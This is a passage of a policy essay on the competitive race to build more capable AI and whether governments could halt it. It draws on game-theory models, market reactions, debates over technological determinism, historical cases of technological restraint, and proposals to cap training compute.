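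People disagree about whether a careful company does more good than harm by competing. Such a company can study the most advanced models and show others that precautions are affordable, but it also gives its rivals one more competitor to fear. Every company can tell itself that its rivals are less careful, but at most one can be right, so most companies that rely on this argument must be wrong about themselves.

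The fear has also created more competitors. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop such a powerful technology alone. In 2021, people who had left OpenAI partly over safety founded Anthropic. A researcher who leaves the industry, as Coxon did, does not add a competitor, but the company can hire a replacement. Resignations probably matter more because the public learns from them and because a company would struggle if many experts left at once.

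A project can also continue after the fear that started it has gone. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany would not. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned this, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. By then they had a war against Japan to win, a vast investment to justify and a problem they wanted to solve.

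Reliable evidence that rivals were holding back would weaken the fear of falling behind. There is some sign that company leaders would welcome such restraint. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. But these statements commit them to little as long as each can wait for the others to slow down first.

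### Curiosity, prestige and customers

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they do it first and argue about what to do with it afterwards. In 2015, when Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton why he continued his research despite his fears about how people would use AI, Hinton admitted that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Discovery also brings public rewards. Hinton shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, and a company whose model helps to prove a famous theorem finds it easier to recruit brilliant graduates.

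Scientists can change what they admire, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Researchers also depend more on funders than they used to. Training a leading model takes a great deal of expensive hardware, so a researcher's ambition leads to a more capable system only if investors or governments pay for it. They could also pay for equally interesting work on how existing models operate.

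Customer demand gives companies a reason to build more capable AI whether or not researchers are curious. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that companies renting out AI chips say they have customers lined up for years ahead. Each customer gets the whole benefit of a better assistant and adds almost nothing to the overall danger, so even a worried customer has little reason to refuse. Firms may feel they have no choice if their competitors are already using AI.

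But people who buy AI may also vote to restrict it. Polls cited in the analysis of Chinese progress found that about eight in ten Americans want more regulation. Customers also want specific things, such as working software or a correct diagnosis, and might be satisfied with a model that does little else. Their demand helps explain why companies build useful AI, but it is a weaker explanation for why some aim for superintelligence.

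### Why rivals who prefer restraint may still race

Suppose two companies, or two states, each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is the better choice whatever the other player does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

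These payoffs leave out the danger of an AI catastrophe, which could harm the loser of the race as much as the winner. So suppose that both players lose 2 whenever anyone races.

| Choices | Payoffs without the danger | Payoffs with the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0 each |

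Holding back is now the better reply to a rival who holds back, since it yields 3 rather than 2. But racing is still the better reply to a rival who races, since it yields 0 rather than −1. Whether each player holds back therefore depends on whether it trusts the other to do the same.

The amount of trust they need depends on the danger. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back and *d* the damage to each player if anyone races. Holding back is worth 3*p* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth (4 − *d*)*p* + (2 − *d*)(1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore worth *pd* − 1 more than racing, so a player should hold back if *p* is greater than 1/*d*. When the damage is 2, the player must be more than 50% confident that the rival will hold back. When it is 5, anything over 20% is enough. If the damage is 1 or less, even complete trust gives the player no reason to hold back.

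A single government that thinks the warnings about AI are exaggerated can start a race. It will race whatever its rival does, and the rival, even if it takes the warnings seriously, will race too because it expects to be left behind otherwise. Trump's remark that people were "bringing up things that won't happen" gives a cautious Chinese leader reason to expect no restraint from him.

The game also assumes that a second racer does not add to the damage. If a second racer raised the damage from 2 to 4, two racers would get −2 each, and a player who stayed out while the other raced would get −1, so holding back would be the better choice even then. Much of the disagreement between people who leave AI companies and people who stay may be about how much damage another racer adds. People have a reason to continue if they think one more competitor makes little difference, but should stop, even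 alone, if they think it makes the race much more dangerous.

Real competitors also make many choices while watching one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, links unsafe development to losing ground. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which each of two companies moves forward 1 step per round if it develops safely, at a cost, or 1.5 steps if it doesn't. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds. The leader wins a prize but may then suffer a setback, which is more likely the more unsafe choices it has made. In any single round, unsafe development pays better, because the risk comes only at the end. AI models that played the game tended towards extreme strategies, while people's choices varied more. Both groups had far less at stake than a real company would, but the result may matter to companies that take strategic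 advice from AI.

### How the number of teams affects the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rival teams would sacrifice to build AI first. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

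Dropping every precaution adds 1 point to a team's score. If *μ* is small, that point can make up for almost any lack of skill, but if *μ* is large, the more skilful team usually wins anyway.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams take full precautions if this is 1 or more. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from carelessness.

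Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
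| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when recklessness will help them. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.25, the leader takes only a quarter of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 75%.

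The pattern has exceptions. More teams can make the race safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when both capability and enmity matter little.

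The percentages follow from numbers chosen for illustration, so they are not forecasts. The model also treats precautions only as a handicap, although customers will pay more for a system that reliably does what they ask. It counts the harm a disaster does to the teams, but not to anyone else. The effect of adding teams is easier to believe than any particular figure. *To regulate or not* (2019) supports it with a different model, finding that more teams make it more likely that at least one ignores safety and wins.

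It is hard to say how many teams are seriously competing to build the most capable AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could afford to compete with the leading companies today. The leading companies release products that their rivals can test, so they come closer to knowing one another's capabilities.

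Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust. In the two-player game, a player who cannot see that the rival is holding back may decide to race. So although openness about capabilities could make an unrestrained race worse, it could still be necessary for ending the race by agreement.

Reducing enmity helps in every version of the model. One proposal for doing this is a windfall clause, a company's promise to share its profits widely if AI makes them enormous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies the proposal with the same model. A team that will receive part of the winner's profits has less reason to cut corners to win. Such a promise would do less to reassure a government that fears military defeat.

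### What the fall in AI shares shows about momentum

In the congressional elections of 3 November, American voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centres. Two days later, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026), and an index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2% during the day (The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). Investors also worried about debt and about whether AI would earn enough to justify its cost. Prices partly recovered late in the month, but on 4 December Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost another 7% (EconoTimes, *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*).

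The fall shows that voters and lenders can affect the pace. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity that companies were expected to add in the United States in 2028. The analyst Dan Ives expects companies to drop at least a tenth of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres they had planned in the country (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). He now thinks growth in spending will peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029.

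But Ives still expects the large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Their spending would still be growing, only more slowly, and the chips they have already bought remain useful even if their shares fall. The Bank of England also expects the industry's need for finance to rise again next year. Some construction may move abroad rather than stop. Meta's president said that every large cloud company was now asking whether to build outside the United States.

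Share prices have also misled people about AI before. Technology shares fell sharply in July and had recovered by the second week of August (Subhani, 2026, *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype*). In 1840s Britain, railway companies went on opening thousands of miles of track while railway shares lost more than half their value. A long financial squeeze would be more serious, because companies need to borrow to order the next generation of data centres. It might also leave fewer competitors, which would usually reduce the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but a company close to bankruptcy could be tempted to save money on safety.

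### Whether people are talking the race into being

Some critics think the race with China exists largely because Americans keep describing one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress because of their government's priorities and the constraints on their industry. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, makes a similar point, and imagines Xi telling Americans who fear their own AI to do something about it. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation compares belief in the race to the domino theory, which held that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. That theory helped draw the United States into the Vietnam War. The commentary also argues that neither government believes in superintelligence the way the heads of AI companies do.

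A mistaken belief about a rival has helped drive an arms race before. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on closing the "missile gap". In fact the Soviet Union had only a handful, and the United States was ahead. The fear helped justify a large American build-up, which the Soviet Union later matched.

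AI companies also benefit from talk of a race, because it gives them an argument against regulation. Xi's emphasis on using AI throughout industry fits the critics' account. But China might be concentrating on applications because it is short of advanced chips, and it might change course when it gets more. Its intentions are hard to judge from outside, and PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes the United States and China as each seeing the other as the problem.

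A race can become real even if it begins with a false belief that the other side is racing. In the two-player game with the danger included, a player who expects the other to race should race, which gives the other good reason to do the same. Correcting the belief early might prevent this, but once both sides have built laboratories and armed forces in response, each can point to the other's buildup as proof. China's intentions explain only part of what American companies do. The companies also compete with one another for customers, investors and researchers, and would still do so if China stopped.

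## Whether a technology can be refused

Money and rivalry explain why companies keep building more capable AI, but not whether governments could make them stop. Technological determinism is the view that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order whatever people choose, so a society that refuses one will get it later or from somebody else. If this is true, a halt can only postpone superintelligence, and people who want humans to stay dominant should spend their effort preparing for it.

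### The case for inevitability

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue about as strongly as anyone has that a technology cannot be refused. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can build barriers, but the water still reaches the valley floor. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

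The argument that a technology cannot be refused starts from the fact that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both went to the American patent office with almost the same design for a telephone, so the world would have had telephones even without Bell.

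Societies that developed apart also ended up with similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' ancestors had been separate from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated fields, cities with streets in a grid, tax officials and kings. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, much as vertebrates and octopuses evolved similar eyes.

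Barnett and colleagues' last argument is that attempts to suppress very useful technologies fail. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition, then gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can hold back a technology with good substitutes, such as nuclear power, and can sometimes delay others. But they predict that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, and they think AI that can do every job would offer them.

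In all three examples of failed suppression, the technology already existed, so a printer, mechanic or programmer only had to copy something known to work. The Catholic monarchs wanted to control what printers published, not abolish printing. Preventing people from copying a proven invention is usually harder than preventing them from developing an expensive new one. A government that tried to halt AI would have to do both, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet, but today's models exist and anyone who obtains the files can copy them.

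### How often people make the same discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of multiple discovery in 1961. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he noted that the scientist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished and that others later made them again. Merton concluded that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that it is the discoveries made only once that need explaining.

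Lists of famous simultaneous discoveries can't establish how common they are, because nobody compiles lists of discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that count more systematically. Researchers who work out the shapes of proteins submit their results to a shared database before they publish, so the database shows when two teams were working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that rivals reached the result first on about 2.5% of projects. Disputes at the American patent office suggest a rate of only 0.02% for patents.

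Clancy uses such figures to estimate what would happen if a team dropped its idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it in any year is *p*, the chance that nobody has after 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That is 67% when *p* is 2% and 54% when *p* is 3%, so most ordinary discoveries would still be missing two decades later. But *p* might be closer to 10% for an idea that everyone can see is important, and the chance then falls to 12%. Promising ideas do attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

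Researchers who lose touch with one another begin to study different things. During the First World War, the subjects of scientific papers from the two sides became less alike every year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy concludes that if human knowledge were lost, people would rediscover the main ideas, but many of the more specialized ones would stay lost.

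*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) is closer to Merton's view. Li and colleagues looked for influential papers that had displaced the earlier work they relied on most, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper without citing the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same earlier work as versions of one discovery. Among 12,564 such papers, a few discoveries had a great many versions. That contradicts Merton's mathematical model, which predicts a much more even spread, but it fits Clancy's point that people crowd around the ideas that look most important.

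But displacing the same predecessor is a loose test of whether two teams made the same discovery. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin and Gosling's X-ray results. Li and colleagues also accept that funding and infrastructure influence how and when breakthroughs happen, and a government considering a halt would care a lot about both.

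Everyone can see that AI is important, and many well-funded teams are working on it. If one company stopped, others would very probably make the same advances before long. But the evidence on multiple discovery comes almost entirely from people who were free to continue their work. Gray could have supplied the telephone without Bell, but neither could have sold many telephones if every government had banned them. The evidence is therefore a good reason to expect one company's refusal to achieve little, but it is almost no help in predicting the effect of a refusal that binds everyone.

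### What must happen eventually

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) makes a more careful claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It states that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, even a capability that nobody funds will eventually arrive, because people may reach it by an indirect route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

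Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to reach. Or people might continue to develop technology in general but never develop a particular technology that they could have developed. A permanent refusal of superintelligence would be an example of the second, so the conjecture assumes that no such refusal lasts and cannot be used to prove that none will.

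If only AI were banned, other research would continue. Engineers would still make faster chips and neuroscientists would still learn more about how brains work, so the ban would become easier to break every decade. If the conjecture is true, people could avoid superintelligence for good only by bringing about a broad end to technological development and accepting stagnation.

But the conjecture sets no date, so it would be just as true if superintelligence arrived in the year 5000 as in 2030. Bostrom also allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen in another place and century, or not at all. He adds that the results of having all these capabilities may depend on the order in which people acquire them, and that people need not use a capability just because they have it.

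### Drago's reply

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago likens the Mechanize essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God decided before anyone's birth whom to save and whom to damn. He thinks the essay appeals to people in the industry because nobody is to blame for what was going to happen anyway. Drago has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works for individual people instead of replacing them.

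Drago's favourite counterexample is the wheel. People in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although the Maya built a paved road more than 60 miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas in South America had llamas but used them only to carry packs. Steep mountain paths may explain why the Incas didn't use carts, but the lack of handcarts in Mexico and Central America is harder to explain. A society can evidently have the parts of a useful technology for centuries without putting them together. However, nobody is known to have refused the wheel, and carts came into use after the Spanish arrived.

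Renewable energy is a better example of deliberate choice. Governments subsidised solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal, and manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they made more of it. The subsidies brought cheap solar power forward, perhaps by decades, which is evidence against the claim that people's choices don't affect the order of inventions. Renewables produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024. Drago puts the figure at close to half, but that is roughly their share of generating capacity. The subsidies did not make people give up coal, and the world burned a record amount of it that year.

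Drago also complains that nothing could prove the Mechanize thesis wrong. If a society does without a technology for a thousand years, a determinist can say that it will come later, or, if governments held it back, that its advantages were not decisive. This is a fair complaint about the claim that everything arrives eventually. But historians can test the prediction about overwhelming advantages if they judge a technology's advantages by what people believed at the time, not by whether anyone went on to build it.

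He is less convincing when he says that a company which really thought automation inevitable would not need to recruit anyone. It could still recruit to make automation come sooner, as Barnett and colleagues openly want to do, or to profit from getting there first. But belief in inevitability does make recruitment easier, since an engineer who feels uneasy about the work can reason that somebody else would do it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology doesn't drive history, influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

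Drago would like the few people capable of advancing AI to work on systems that help humans do their jobs and on very capable narrow tools, such as those that predict protein shapes. He expects a large market for the first kind, because workers will pay for anything that keeps them employable, and he expects the products to improve as more people use them. He concedes that this market would shrink if too many people had already lost their wages. The comparison to solar power is also imperfect, because electricity from a solar panel is as good as electricity from a coal plant, but a person with an AI assistant may do worse work than the AI alone, as eventually happened in chess.

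Determinists are right that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could have made a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. Within those limits, people can change which technologies come first and sometimes delay one for a long time. No example could show that they can refuse one forever, because somebody might still build it later. We can therefore learn from historical cases only how long people have held back from technologies that looked very useful, and what ended that restraint.

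### Counting what people never built

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has collected about 160 possible cases of technological restraint, though he says many need further work. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a selection, in fields ranging from weapons to weaving. For centuries the English did without mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

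AI development has also been set back. In the early 1990s the American military's research agency cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing. Neural networks may have arrived decades late because the hardware and funding of the time favoured a rival approach. Nobody was trying to prevent AI in either case, and the delay ended once the hardware improved.

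Abandoned technologies are hard to count. The weapons that arms control failed to prevent are well known because they exist, whereas a cancelled project may leave only a file in an archive. Maas thinks people therefore underestimate how often restraint works. They may also assume that any technology a government gave up was useless, even when officials gave it up because of its danger or a treaty.

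The opposite mistake is to count every case in which people did not build something as restraint, since it takes little self-control to give up a machine that works poorly. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century partly because drivers thought petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the day were also heavy and gave the cars a short range. Nuclear-powered aircraft, another of his cases, were expensive as well as dangerous.

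Some invented numbers illustrate how much these biases could matter. Suppose historians know of 20 technologies that people tried and failed to stop and 10 that they stopped. Restraint seems to have worked a third of the time. If historians have found only a fifth of the successes, there were really 50, and the success rate was 71%. But if hardly anybody wanted 40 of those 50 technologies, the rate for attractive technologies is back to a third. So no catalogue can supply a reliable rate, and a few closely examined cases are more useful than a long list.

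### Guns in Japan

One case in Verfassungsblog is a 250-year ban on firearms by the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, did much to make the story famous. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), he argued that the Japanese had used guns skilfully in their civil wars but returned to the sword after 1637 and used almost no guns for two centuries. Perrin took this as proof that people can live well, and in a civilised way, without economic growth. In *A Giant Step Back*, a review of the book, Watt (1979) enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved this.

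Historians of Japan have since rejected much of the story. Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that a decree of 1588 ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, including guns, but its main purpose was to stop them wearing swords, a mark of the warrior class. Peasants went on using guns to hunt and to protect their crops from animals. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, they owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836.

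But the shogunate did restrict guns. The blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth's view that the government deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of firearms, and that guns did not simply become irrelevant in peacetime. "Ended" is too strong, since licensed gunsmiths kept working, but by 1700 they made far fewer guns than fifty years earlier, and the design changed little.

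For about two centuries, Japan gave up the large-scale use of guns in war and most of the effort to improve them. It could do this safely because one government dominated the country, limited foreign trade and had no serious enemies. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to open its ports. Fifteen years later, regional lords whose troops carried modern imported rifles overthrew the Tokugawa shogunate. Countries that fear one another could not do what the Tokugawa did, though a world government might be able to.

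### Cloning and nuclear power

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries have since banned reproductive cloning, which would produce a child with the same genes as an existing person. Nearly 30 years later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned child. Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys with a similar method by 2018, so biology is probably not the only obstacle.

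Barnett and colleagues call human cloning a genuine counterexample, but they argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. Their argument is persuasive, because a clone of a brilliant physicist would start life as a baby and might not become a physicist. Most people who want a child and cannot conceive have other options, such as IVF. The danger was also obvious, because Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. The ban on human cloning has held so far, but few people wanted the technology.

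Low costs do make such rules easy to break. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. Almost all of his colleagues considered this reckless, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. One researcher was enough to break the norm, although the practice has not become common since.

Americans held back from nuclear power, a technology they already used and many experts thought would dominate. In 1973 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20%. Regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, although existing plants kept running.

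The United States never banned new nuclear plants. Regulations became stricter, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, while interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. New reactors became too expensive, and utilities could burn coal and gas instead. In this case, ordinary regulation and high costs were enough to hold back a major technology without a police state. But Americans could forgo new reactors without giving up electricity, and France meanwhile came to get most of its power from reactors. American interest revived when large customers needed more electricity, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart.

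### Nuclear and biological weapons

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the fair test of whether a technology can be refused, because no ordinary weapon can replace them. Nobody prevented their invention. The United States built the first ones in secret during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. But the weapons spread much less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s. Nine have them today. According to Verfassungsblog, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

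Several things made it easier for countries to forgo nuclear weapons. American allies such as West Germany and South Korea could rely on American weapons for protection instead of building their own. Making the material for a bomb takes large, expensive plants that other countries can often detect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows inspectors to check whether members are diverting material from power stations. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb three years later.

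The prediction that nobody can stop a technology with overwhelming advantages therefore held for the first bomb, but most of the countries that could have built one did not. Similar restraint with AI might not be enough. Humanity has been able to live with nine nuclear powers because a nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody decides to use it. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could end human dominance, a treaty would fail even if it stopped every country but one.

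Biological weapons are the closest the world has come to refusing a technology. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, and a 1972 treaty bans their development, production and stockpiling. Nearly every country has joined, and none openly has a programme. Yet the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

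The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Complying was easier for the United States because it had little to lose. Germs are slow, unpredictable weapons that can infect the attacker's own troops, and the country already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union cheated for about two decades and gained no decisive advantage. A country that cheated on a ban on AI might gain much more.

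### Where AI fits

| Technology | Advantage to whoever has it | Substitutes | Visibility | Cost of entry | What people gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Large in war, small in a long peace | Swords and bows, while no enemy had better guns | Workshops easy to license, village guns harder to trace | Low | Large-scale use in war and most improvement, for about 200 years |
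| Reproductive cloning | Small and slow | IVF and other ways to have children | Low, as a small clinic could do it | Low | Cloned children, for nearly 30 years so far |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Moderate | Coal, gas and later renewables | Very high | High | New reactors, for more than 30 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's weapons, for some countries | Fairly high | High | Weapons in most countries that considered them, but not the invention |
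| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Low | Fairly low | Open programmes, for about 50 years, with large-scale Soviet cheating |
| More capable AI | Very large if people can control it | Existing models and narrow tools, for some purposes | High for large data centres, low for what runs inside them | Very high for the leaders, lower for those who follow | Nothing comparable so far |

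AI is a poor candidate for restraint by most criteria. Its military advantages could rival those of nuclear weapons, and unlike them, it also makes money. Maas notes in Verfassungsblog that states and institutions have given up technologies more easily when development was long and uncertain with nothing useful to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the technology, or when the public disliked it. AI companies sell each improvement as they make it, and several of them compete. Public opinion may be changing, since most Americans now want more regulation, but that doesn't mean they want to give up AI.

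The comparison is more encouraging on cost and visibility. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they do it in data centres as conspicuous as uranium plants. But, as with a vaccine plant, an inspector could not tell permitted from forbidden work by looking, because chips training a forbidden model look the same as chips answering customers' questions.

Much depends on how much advantage governments expect from AI. Barnett and colleagues assume that whoever adopts the most capable AI will benefit from it. That is likely while people can control the systems, but a superintelligence that ignored its owner's wishes would be as useless to an army as a plague that killed both sides. If governments became convinced that they could not control a superintelligence, AI would move in the table from the position of nuclear weapons towards that of biological weapons, which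 countries found easier to give up. Governments would still want the most capable AI that they could control, but nobody knows exactly where that limit lies, and each would be tempted to go a little closer to it than its rivals.

None of these cases is a precedent for refusing superintelligence for ever. Several are precedents for delays of decades, though for technologies that were less profitable than AI or had better substitutes. Changing the order of inventions requires less of people than refusing one, because nobody has to give anything up. Governments paid for solar panels before they were competitive, and they could also pay for better ways to control AI before companies build systems that need them. A delay would allow more time for that work, but it would become harder to maintain. Governments might need to watch only a few enormous data centres at first, but a great many small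 ones after thirty years of progress in chips and methods.

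## What it would take to stop the development of AI

To halt AI development, governments would have to agree on what to forbid, how to detect and respond to breaches, and what conditions would end the halt. Inspectors would struggle to enforce a law that simply banned superintelligence, because nobody can be sure how capable a model will be before training it. Most proposals therefore limit the amount of computation used in training, which people can measure in advance.

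### Why chips are the usual point of control

AI companies need data, methods, skilled people and computing power. Data and methods can be sent abroad electronically, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they move. Computing power depends on chips, which somebody has to make, ship, house and supply with electricity. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. A handful of governments could therefore count new chips as they left the factory.

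Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ of these per second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that, so one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need 29,000 chips for 100 days. The chips would cost roughly $900 million and use as much electricity as a town, which makes them hard to hide. A run of 10²² operations needs only three chips for the same period, and they fit in one computer.

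Inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing just by counting them. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than answering customers' questions does, so inspectors could hinder training by restricting the connections between groups of chips. They could also rerun a random sample of the work a data centre has logged and check that the results match. But reinforcement learning makes training more like answering customers' questions, because a model in that stage of training spends much of its time producing attempted answers.

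### Aguirre's limits and a draft treaty

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Anthony Aguirre (2024), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping both the computation anyone may use to train a model and the speed at which a trained model may run. Speed needs its own limit because a model that thought a thousand times faster than people could do years of planning in a day. Aguirre estimated that a system like GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to handle text at human speed. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and he suggested that 10²⁵ might mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them.

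National laws and an international agreement would set Aguirre's limits, and security features in the chips would help enforce them. For instance, a chip could prevent a model from running above a set speed, or issue cryptographic proof of how much computation went into training it. Aguirre thinks people could get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI within the limits. He gives no date for lifting them, and thinks people should not build AI that exceeds them "now, perhaps not ever".

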